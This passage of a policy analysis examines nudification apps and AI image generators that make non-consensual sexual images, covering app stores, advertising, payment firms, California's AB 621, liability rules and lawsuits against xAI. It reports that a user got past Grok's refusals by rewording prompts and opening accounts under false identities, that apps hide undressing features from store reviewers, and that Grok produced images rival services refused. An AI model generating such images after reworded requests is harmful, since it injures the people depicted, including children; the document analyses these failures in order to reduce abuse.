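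A better measure of the trade would include only apps sold for this purpose. When Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján questioned Apple, Google and Meta in November, they wrote that apps advertised on Meta's platforms as generators of non-consensual sexual images had earned more than $100 million (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026).

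In the October test, the stores' age limits left many of the apps available to accounts with parental controls. On Apple's store, the controls cut the number of available apps from 61 to 24. On Google's, the account with controls could get 51 apps and the one without could get 47. Both companies rely on developers' descriptions to set age ratings, so an app with a false description can be rated suitable for children. The test did not measure how many teenagers use these apps.

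Many of the developers may be careless rather than abusive. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make fake nudes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Developers market these apps as a way to make friends laugh. After the Tech Transparency Project contacted a Polish developer in January, he released a version with stronger checks on uploads and results, and said the app should never have produced such pictures. A store could get the same result by requiring any app that edits photos of people to pass a short test before listing it. Staff could use synthetic pictures for the test, as the researchers did.

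### Search results and removals inside the stores

App stores also sell advertising and suggest searches, which gives them a more active role than just hosting other companies' apps. In April the project found that an advertisement for a nudify app was the top result in three of its searches of Apple's store. 404 Media noted that Apple controls all the advertising there. Google had shown promoted results for similar searches in 2024, despite its own advertising policy. By October both stores were blocking several of the most explicit search terms, but searches for ordinary editing tools still produced apps that could undress people in images.

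Apple and Google can act quickly after a journalist contacts them. In January, Google removed 31 apps within hours of confirming that it was reviewing them. But the October removals were a much smaller share of the apps the researchers found. By 28 September, Google had removed six of the at least 51 apps that had been available to the test accounts. Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules, so the gap may partly reflect a narrower definition than the researchers used.

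Removing an app from a store also doesn't stop people who have already installed it from using it. The apps kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's test phones after the stores had deleted them. To stop those copies, the web host would have to shut down the servers that make the pictures.

### Apps that change after review

Some developers show the store's reviewers a harmless app and add the undressing feature later. A *WIRED* investigation published in November 2026 described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that did this. They looked harmless until a user installed them, and then a hidden deepfake interface appeared. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

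Apple removed 19 apps afterwards, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive deepfake tools* (2026). That number isn't directly comparable with the 400, which includes websites and apps in Google's store. In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, Apple had tightened its rules against hidden features and expressly banned apps that generate NCII. Sherman points out that the old rules already prohibited these apps, so stopping them depends on whether Apple checks them again after approval.

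When a network can relaunch an app cheaply, how quickly a store removes each copy matters more than how many it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that putting a renamed copy in the store costs a developer $2,000 and the copy earns $1,000 a week. If the store takes ten weeks to find it, the developer makes $8,000 and does it again. If the store finds it in a week, the developer loses $1,000 each time and has no reason to continue. To find copies that quickly, the store would have to link new accounts to old ones through shared code, servers or bank details. The senators asked Apple and Google about their ability to identify repeat offenders.

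AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates, reported that many of the apps removed in January soon returned under new names. It gave no figures, and there is no good count.

### Advertising on Meta

Meta bans advertisements for nudification services on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company in the city's courts to stop the company from placing them, alleging that it had repeatedly got around Meta's advertisement checks. Neither side appears to have announced a result. Suing one advertiser may deter others that have assets a court can reach, but it costs far more than refusing the advertisement.

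Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* shows why Meta should be able to refuse such ads. At least 5,909 of them, about half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. A list of banned addresses and advertisers would have stopped these ads, and better image recognition might help with the rest.

Advertising also sends users to the app stores. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes an app with more than 100,000 downloads that ran hundreds of sexual advertisements on Meta while Google rated it suitable for everyone. Google deleted it and two related apps when Indicator asked about them. Google's reviewers could have found the same advertisements in Meta's public ad library.

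Some of the advertisements were themselves illegal. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that Meta had failed to detect 332 advertisements containing child sexual abuse material that year, some made from photos of real children. Meta took days to remove the advertisements, many of which promoted nudify apps, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

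### Customers who advertise for credits

*It Takes a Forum*, presented at the CCS computer security conference in November 2026, examines promotion outside advertising networks. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from a 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities about sexual AI images, all dating from 9 June to 21 November 2025.

The researchers read samples by hand and developed labels for who was taking part, what each post did and which tools it mentioned. The six participant labels cover people who share generated images, teach, make requests, socialise, promote services or are long-standing members of the community. One post can have several labels, and extra labels mark posts about children or private individuals. Software then labelled the rest of the 4chan comments. On 200 test posts, it recognised tools well (an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect)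 and actions less well (0.68). For Reddit, the researchers used a simpler and more reliable method, searching for the names of 54 commercial nudification services. A check by hand found one error in 400 posts.

On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned one of these 54 services. Two-thirds of these posts and comments included a referral link, and only one mentioned consent. The services give customers free credits for bringing in a buyer, so customers do the marketing. The average promoter posted links only 2.4 times, and some replied to popular posts with links of their own. Because over a thousand people posted the links, banning the busiest accounts would achieve little, but Reddit could block all links to the services.

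Mentions of the most promoted service fell sharply in October 2025, after it changed its terms to let it end its rewards and cancel customers' credits. The paper treats this as evidence that action by a provider can reduce promotion. That reading is fair, but it rests on one service, and some of its customers moved to others. In one thread, a user hoped a bot that had vanished from Telegram would come back, because another bot always had.

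The 4chan users were mostly not customers of these businesses. Three-quarters of their requests for tools were for ones they could use to make images themselves, and 30% of reactions to links to commercial services were negative. Pressure on suppliers would hardly affect this group. The board also taught newcomers. Of 71 named users who began posting generated images during the study, 40 had first interacted with someone who taught others. This doesn't establish that the teaching led them to start posting, because the paper has no comparison group and keen users may simply ask more questions.

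Few people who asked for an image on that board seem to have received one. The paper counts 62 answers to 17,702 requests, or 0.4%, while Cui and colleagues matched replies to about 23% of requests on a different 4chan board. The 0.4% figure is probably too low, because the researchers analysed only text and the software missed some replies. If many requests do fail, some of these people may turn to commercial services, which would make the suppliers of those services more important.

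### Payment firms and search engines

*It Takes a Forum* recommends stricter rules for payment firms, model hosts and file-sharing services, but it did not measure any payments. The best evidence that payment firms have leverage is still the case of Civitai, a known company that wanted to keep its processor. A nudification service can more easily misrepresent its business to a processor.

In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general sent letters asking payment companies to stop serving sellers of non-consensual sexual fakes, and search engines to limit results that lead people to the tools for making them. The requests were not binding, and the companies have not published how many sellers they dropped or how many results they changed, so it is impossible to tell whether the letters worked. It would have helped if the attorneys general had also asked for those two numbers.

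A search engine has a simpler task than a payment firm because it can see how the site describes what it sells. It can remove the site from its results or show help for victims above them. Neither step stops people who already have the site's address, but new users usually don't have it.

### San Francisco's lawsuit and letters

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, started with the operators, suing the people behind 16 nudification websites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 ten of them had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Operators are hard to find, so this is a better result than might be expected. But it took most of a year, and a site that blocks Californians is still available to everyone else. The count also doesn't show whether the same people opened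 new sites.

In July 2026 Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026). Apple removed several within days, Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. The letters were faster and cheaper than the lawsuit, but they covered only 13 listings, and the researchers found far more that autumn.

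Others want states to go further. In May, a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the coalition.

### California's AB 621

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, makes a company liable for knowingly helping a service that makes sexual deepfakes. The law presumes that a supplier knows if it still supplies the service 30 days after receiving evidence that the service is breaking the law. A person shown in a deepfake can claim up to $50,000 without proving the amount of their loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can also sue.

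The notice solves a recurring problem in secondary liability law, which is establishing that a supplier knew about a specific customer's conduct. A web host with a million customers has no particular reason to look at any one of them, and after *Cox* general knowledge of misuse would not be enough to make it liable in a copyright case. Once the host has a letter that names the site and gives examples of what it sells, it can no longer claim ignorance of that customer. It then has a month to check, compared with the 48 hours a platform gets to remove an image. A month is too long for an app store, which can test an app the same day, but reasonable for a payment firm that has to ask a bank about the seller.

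AB 621 has two weak points. The 30 days start again whenever a service moves to a supplier that has received no evidence, so a service that changes hosts every month could avoid ever reaching the deadline. A list of notices shared among suppliers would help. It is also unclear how much of the law is enforceable under Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws. No court appears to have decided either point.

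### What the Google Play ruling suggests

A ruling from September 2026 suggests that app stores will be hard to sue. People who had lost money to fake investment apps filed a proposed class action against Google, alleging that it had falsely advertised its store as safe. A federal judge in California dismissed the case under Section 230 but let the plaintiffs file a revised complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

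The plaintiffs' claim failed even though they based it on Google's own promises. Someone depicted in a fake nude would have more difficulty with that argument, because she never downloaded the app or relied on anything Google said about it. She would be suing Google for distributing another company's product, which is close to what Section 230 was written to protect.

She has better arguments about the store's other activities. In 2022 a different federal judge in California held that Section 230 did not protect Apple, Google and Facebook from claims that they had processed payments for allegedly illegal casino apps. Taking a commission on a sale isn't publishing, but an advertisement that the store sells and places at the top of its search results is harder to classify, since courts often treat advertisements as someone else's content too. Payment firms have the weakest claim to the immunity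 because they publish nothing, so AB 621 will probably work best against them.

### Objections to using suppliers as police

Card companies are private firms and can end lawful businesses without a hearing. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped card payments on Pornhub after reports of abuse on the site. Pornhub then deleted millions of videos from unverified users, probably including a good deal of abuse, but performers who had done nothing wrong lost income. In 2025 the games marketplace itch.io hid all its adult games from search after pressure from payment firms. Civitai's ban also covered pictures of real people that were suitable for children. A payment firm earns little from any one adult business and risks a scandal, so dropping the whole category is the safe choice.

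Officials can also use suppliers to suppress speech that they could not ban themselves. In 2015 a sheriff in Illinois wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified-ads site with adult ads, and both did. A federal appeals court held that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment by using the threat of government power to cut off the site's income. An attorney general who asks payment firms in general terms to drop "deepfake" sellers runs a similar risk. It is much safer to send a letter that identifies a service, gives evidence that it breaks a named law and lets a court decide if the firm disagrees.

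These objections are weak against a rule about nudification services, though they are strong against broad rules about sexual content. A performer who sells her own pictures doesn't need a tool that undresses strangers. If a supplier drops only services that advertise undressing people, or that still do it after a warning, few lawful sellers should lose their accounts. Suppliers should also tell a service why it is being dropped and offer a quick appeal, because a general photo editor with a faulty filter deserves a chance to fix it. AB 621 doesn't guarantee that chance, and a cautious payment firm could use the 30 days to close the account instead of checking it.

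Suppliers further down the chain argue that they can't see how customers use a service. Sign-in providers and card companies can't see the pictures, but they can read the service's home page, and after a notice they don't need to search for the service. The argument is much less convincing from an app store, which reviews each app before listing it and can repeat the researchers' test on any phone.

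Some services will survive the loss of every mainstream supplier by taking cryptocurrency, using hosts that ignore complaints and finding customers on forums. They will probably be smaller, since a teenager who sees an advertisement on Instagram and pays through an app store is unlikely to follow them there. No study has measured a service's customers before and after it lost its suppliers, so the size of the drop is unknown. Payment firms and app stores have the sales records to measure it, and regulators could ask for them.

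## Dividing responsibility when several parties contribute

Several companies may each have had a chance to stop the same image. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photo to an editing app. The app sends his request to a model that another company developed and runs, and returns a realistic nude of her. He posts the picture on a social network, which ignores her reports for a month. If she sues all four and wins, the court has to decide how much each of them owes her, and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay.

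### Who pays when the user can't

Suppose a jury puts the victim's loss at $1 million, made up of $200,000 for economic loss, such as therapy costs and missed work, and $800,000 for distress. The jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the user, 30% to the developer, 15% to the app and 5% to the network. The user has no money.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the full $1 million, although she can't collect it more than once. She could collect it all from the developer and leave the developer to pursue the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so she bears the user's half of the loss herself if the user can't pay.

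Many US states combine joint liability, under which one defendant can owe the whole sum, with several liability, under which each owes only its share. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole sum only if it is more than 50% responsible. California generally applies joint liability to economic loss and several liability to distress.

| Rule | What she can collect | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
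| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| California's general rule | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Texas's general rule | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Several only | $500,000 | $500,000 |

California's rule disadvantages people depicted in fake nudes because most of their loss is distress. Texas also lets a defendant ask the jury to assign responsibility to an unidentified criminal, so most of the award could be assigned to an anonymous user who is never found. This makes the dispute over whether xAI's cases belong in Texas more important than it looks.

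Dividing the loss by fault has the odd effect that the company pays less for failing to stop a user who behaved worse, because his share is larger. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, avoids this. Under its rule, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The rule suits image generators well, since checks on undressing requests are meant to stop people who intend to abuse the service.

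The main objection is that a small app with 15% of the responsibility could owe $650,000. A court could instead divide the user's unpaid half among the three companies in proportion to their own shares. The developer would then pay $600,000, the app $300,000 and the network $100,000, and the woman would receive the full $1 million.

In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the network from her claim, so she might lose its share too. European law is more favourable to her. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and these can include a developer whose defective model is a component of the app. The GDPR has a similar rule for organisations that share responsibility for misusing personal data.

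### Recovering the money from the other defendants

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, a right called contribution. It cannot collect from a user who has no money, though, and the right may not exist for some federal claims. In two 1981 cases, the US Supreme Court held that defendants sued under federal statutes had no right to contribution because Congress had not provided one. Masha's Law, under which the Tennessee plaintiffs are suing xAI over images of them as children, does not appear to provide one either.

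In the original Tennessee *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs ask for $150,000 per violation from each defendant, although they also describe the statute as granting that sum per victim. If the court accepts the first reading, each company would owe its own fixed amount regardless of what the others did, so there would be no shared damages to divide.

### xAI's suit against a user

A company can also try to pass on its costs through an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one party promises to cover another's losses. xAI's terms require users to cover claims, damages and legal fees "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of Grok, the pictures it makes for them or their breach of the rules. Masnick quotes the clause in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

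xAI relied on this clause on 14 July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It was one of the first cases an AI company had brought against a user for making explicit material, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and turned ordinary photos into explicit ones. It says that Grok refused his requests but that he kept rewording them. xAI wants damages and a permanent ban, The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reported.

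If xAI proves this, the man bears heavy blame, because he knew the rules and worked to defeat them. But the same facts could help the people suing xAI, because they would show that its service recognised abusive requests and kept accepting new ones from the same person. How damaging that is depends on how many requests the service refused and how soon xAI closed each account.

It is also unclear what loss the man has caused xAI. Masnick found no sign that the people in his pictures had sued the company, so there may be no claim for him to cover yet.

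Even with such a claim, the clause may not cover much. Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly says so, and apply the same rule to strict liability and legal costs. The passage Masnick quotes mentions neither negligence nor defective products. If Texas law governs, the clause probably wouldn't cover the main claims in the current lawsuits against xAI, that it designed Grok badly. Courts also generally refuse to let a company pass on the cost of its own deliberate wrongdoing.

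The user must also have agreed to the indemnity clause. In *Skaggs*, the Grok privacy case, xAI couldn't enforce its choice-of-court clause because Grok's screens gave users inadequate notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The same reasoning could defeat an indemnity clause. Many users are teenagers, and in most US states a minor can cancel a contract.

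The clause doesn't bind a depicted person who never agreed to it, and it doesn't reduce what xAI owes her. But it could reduce what she collects from the user. If he has $50,000 and both she and xAI have claims against him, every dollar that goes to xAI is one she can't collect. Courts or legislators could fix this by requiring that the people depicted be paid before the company.

### The allegation that xAI licensed its model

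The original Tennessee complaint raised a harder problem, because the man who made the images used a phone app rather than the Grok chatbot or X. WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk’s xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reported that the plaintiffs relied on information from the police to connect the unnamed app with xAI. They alleged that the app's operator had licensed xAI's technology or otherwise bought access to it, and that xAI used the operator as a "cut-out or middleman" to avoid liability (Loller, 2026, *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk’s xAI*).

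The plaintiffs alleged the licence "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it existed but had no first-hand knowledge of it. They reasoned that xAI keeps its image models on its own servers, so any app that uses them must send its requests there. They also cited xAI's announcement of a programming interface for Grok's image tools, which listed business customers. But xAI made that announcement on 28 January 2026, and the images date from the second half of 2025. The announcement shows that xAI sells access to other companies, but not that this app had access when the images were made.

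The allegation has since changed. In their amended complaint of July 2026, the plaintiffs say that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", Michigan Public reported. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser now describe one proposed class of people whose photos were altered with Grok, and another whose photos were altered through apps built on Stability AI's models. An app can use more than one model, so both accounts could be true, but the case that xAI supplied this app looks weaker than it did in March. The two women who joined the suit in July allege that the men who targeted them used Grok directly, so their claims don't depend on which model the app used.

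Which model the app used affects what the plaintiffs can prove. If the images came from xAI's servers, they can argue that xAI produced, held and distributed CSAM. If the app's operator ran Stable Diffusion on its own computers, Stability AI never received the girls' photos, so the case against it has to rest on how it trained and released its models.

The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI strengthened the safeguards in Stable Diffusion 2, then weakened them after users complained that the new restrictions were "prude", according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Michigan Public cites research that partly supports this. Version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual images. Stability AI says that safety is a top priority.

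If the plaintiffs prove that sequence, Stability AI could hardly claim that a safer model was impossible, because it had already released one. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the restrictions would probably have prevented these images, which is difficult when outsiders can retrain an open-weight model.

The change of allegation also shows how hard it is for the person depicted to identify the developer. Police had the man's phone, but there was still doubt about whose model he had used. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, proposes that apps disclose which models they use. That would cost very little and spare people from suing the wrong company.

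### Who controls the safeguards in another firm's app

When an app uses somebody else's model, control depends mostly on whose computers run it.

| Safeguard | The model runs on the developer's servers | The app runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Developer | Developer, though the app can retrain the model |
| Checking requests and finished pictures | Developer and app | App |
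| Asking for the depicted person's consent | App | App |
| Closing a user's account | App | App |
| Cutting off the app | Developer | The app's hosting, payment and other suppliers |

A developer that runs the model can check every picture, but it may know only which app sent the request. If one user makes 50 abusive requests among thousands of ordinary ones, the developer may not notice that they came from the same person. The app could solve this by labeling each user's requests with a unique code that doesn't reveal the user's name.

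xAI's business terms require customers to follow its acceptable use policy. A contract like this gives the developer grounds to drop an abusive app, but it protects nobody unless the developer looks for violations. The developer could test an app before giving it access, and then check samples of the pictures it requests.

In US product law, a component supplier is usually not liable for a dangerous finished product unless the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A model developer would argue that the app using its model should have added its own checks. That argument is weak if the developer's own servers turned a clothed photo into a nude, particularly if the developer blocks such pictures in its own app.

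Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that if a company builds on a model and removes its safeguards, that company should be liable and the model's developer should not. This is fair when the safeguards were hard to remove, but too lenient on the developer if the only safeguard was a separate filter that the company could leave out. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the company can't remove the safeguards unless the developer lets it, so a developer that sells access with weaker checks should share the liability.

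### Comparing duties by the number of images they stop

Liability decides who pays, but legislators also need to know which duty would stop the most abuse. For a duty that prevents images, a rough estimate is:

Images prevented = attempts × share passing through the party × share blocked × (1 − share that moves elsewhere)

Suppose, for illustration, that people make 1,000 attempts to create an intimate image of someone without consent. Mainstream generation services receive 600 of these attempts and block 540, but 30% of the blocked users succeed elsewhere. A duty on these services to block such attempts would then prevent 70% of 540, or 378 images.

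To estimate the effect of removal, suppose that without any such duty all 1,000 attempts produce an image. Suppose also that users post 40% of the images on platforms that comply with the law, the people depicted report half of those, and the platforms take down 95% of the reported images. That removes 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 190 images, though other people may already have seen them.

| Change in assumptions | Prevented by generation services | Removed by platforms |
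|---|---|---|
| None | 378 | 190 |
| 70% of blocked users succeed elsewhere | 162 | 190 |
| Services receive only 25% of attempts | 158 | 190 |
| Services block only 40% | 168 | 190 |
| Users post 80% on complying platforms, and 70% of those images get reported | 378 | 532 |

If the other assumptions stay the same, the services' lead disappears when more than about 65% of blocked users succeed elsewhere, when services receive less than about 30% of attempts, or when they block less than about 45% of the attempts they receive. Several smaller changes combined can have the same effect. For example, if services received 50% of attempts and blocked 70% of those, and half of the blocked users succeeded elsewhere, the duty would prevent 175 images.

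The ranking depends heavily on how many people switch to another service after a refusal, which nobody has measured. Services could help by publishing data on what users do next, at least within their own products. The share of images that people report is also unknown, and testing on Grok suggests that the share a service blocks varies greatly between companies.

The two totals also count different things, because some of the 378 images would have stayed on the user's phone. If users would have shared only half of them, the duty on services prevents 189 shared images, almost the same as the 190 that platforms remove. Prevention would still be better, because nobody sees those 189 images. If removal avoids only half the harm of a shared image, for example because classmates have already seen it, removing 190 avoids about as much harm as preventing 95.

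The duties can also be combined. In the original example, the services prevent 378 images and 622 remain. If platforms remove the same 19% of those, they take down another 118, for a total of 496 images prevented or removed. This is less than 378 plus 190 because the platforms would otherwise have removed some of the images that the services prevented.

The same method gives rough figures for the other parties. Suppose nudification services receive 25% of attempts, pressure on their suppliers stops half of those, and 40% of the affected users find a substitute. That prevents 75 images. Suppose the remaining 15% of attempts involve downloaded models, rules for hosting sites stop 40% of those, and half of the affected users find the files elsewhere. That prevents 30 images. Penalties for users affect all three routes, and someone who is deterred doesn't look for another tool. If penalties deter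 10% of users, they prevent 100 images. They would have to deter about 38% to match the duty on mainstream services.

### The user alone

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that whoever asks for the image is responsible for it. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that xAI's complaint against the South Carolina man opens with Musk's post and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online, but he criticises xAI for omitting from its complaint that Musk helped to popularise the abuse.

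The strongest argument for holding users responsible, rather than companies, is that users are more to blame. The user chooses the victim and usually knows that she hasn't consented, while the company sees one request among millions. A company that has to pay for other people's crimes will also restrict its honest customers.

Holding users responsible works only if the authorities can find them and punish enough of them to deter the rest, which depends partly on the companies. According to the Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers, NCMEC found that 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable by early 2026 because xAI left out the information needed to trace people. A company that wants users to answer for abuse should at least help the police identify them. Rival services also refused requests that Grok fulfilled, which makes it hard to claim that Grok is a neutral tool.

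### The service that generates the image

Heinz and Batista Cabanas report in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, gave the opposite reason for the EU's new ban. He said legislators were acting against the technology because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here." He overstates the problem, since South Korean police have arrested thousands of people for online sexual offences. But he is right to focus on the technology, because a service can stop thousands of attempts with one change, before anybody sees a picture. The operator also earns money from the feature and knows how often its checks fail, which often makes it the cheapest cost avoider.

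Vanessa Baehr-Jones, a lawyer for the Tennessee plaintiffs, told NPR that she wanted to make it a bad business decision to allow this content. Large damages could have that effect on a company with assets and a reputation, but not on an anonymous nudification site.

The case for this position is strongest if most abuse goes through services the law can reach and most blocked users give up. It becomes weaker as models that run on a home computer get easier to use. It also assumes that good safeguards exist, and the difference between Grok and its rivals supports that assumption for simple requests.

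### The platform

Few people argue that platforms should carry the whole burden, but the US Congress came close in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act's only requirement for companies is that platforms remove reported images.

A platform can delete a picture regardless of which tool made it, and a complaint from the person depicted is good evidence that they didn't consent. Requiring platforms to remove reported pictures therefore needn't block many lawful ones, provided platforms can identify false reports.

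The position works only if users post the images where the people depicted can find them, and platforms act before many others have seen them. It offers little to someone whose image circulates elsewhere. One plaintiff in the other California class action against xAI alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her. According to KQED, the images never appeared on X, and she learned of the case only when she was told of his arrest.

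### Every party with a practical means to act

California's legislature adopted a version of this position in AB 621, which makes suppliers liable if they knowingly help a deepfake service. The 47 attorneys general who asked payment firms and search engines to act in 2025 took a similar view. The reasoning is that users can avoid any single company, so the law should give each company a duty that fits what it can see and do. In the worked example, services and platforms together deal with 496 images, while services alone deal with 378.

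Spreading the duty across several companies can weaken it if each assumes that another will catch the abuse. It also imposes costs on many firms, including small ones that rarely encounter the abuse. Whether spreading it is right therefore depends on how much abuse each extra duty prevents beyond what the others prevent, and nobody has good figures on this for suppliers and hosting sites.

Legislators also need to separate the duty to act from the duty to pay damages. A law could reasonably require a payment firm to drop a nudification service after a warning. But making the firm jointly liable for all of a $1 million award when it was only 1% responsible would push it to drop every business that involves nudity. Joint liability is easier to justify for the service that made the image, while minor parties could owe only their own share.

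### Narrow duties that protect speech

In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Masnick repeated his objection that Minnesota did not tailor its nudification law narrowly to abuse. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann support the EU's ban, but they would exempt systems that users can misuse only with considerable effort and would not require consent for art and satire. Both positions reflect the worry that a company facing large fines will block lawful pictures.

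The number of lawful edits refused matters as much here as the number of abusive images prevented. Suppose mainstream services handle 10 million lawful edits alongside the 600 abusive attempts in the example, and wrongly refuse one lawful edit in 1,000. They would refuse 10,000 lawful edits to prevent 378 abusive images, or about 26 for each one. That seems acceptable if most of the refused edits are to holiday photos that the user can edit another way. It is more troubling if they are mainly the work of artists, sex educators or satirists. Companies could publish samples of refused requests to show which is the case.

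The Tennessee plaintiffs claim that no current safeguard can completely stop a model from making explicit images of children while still allowing explicit images of adults. If they are right, a company that must prevent every such image of a child would also have to block lawful adult content. A duty to take reasonable precautions would allow that content, but some abusive images would get through.
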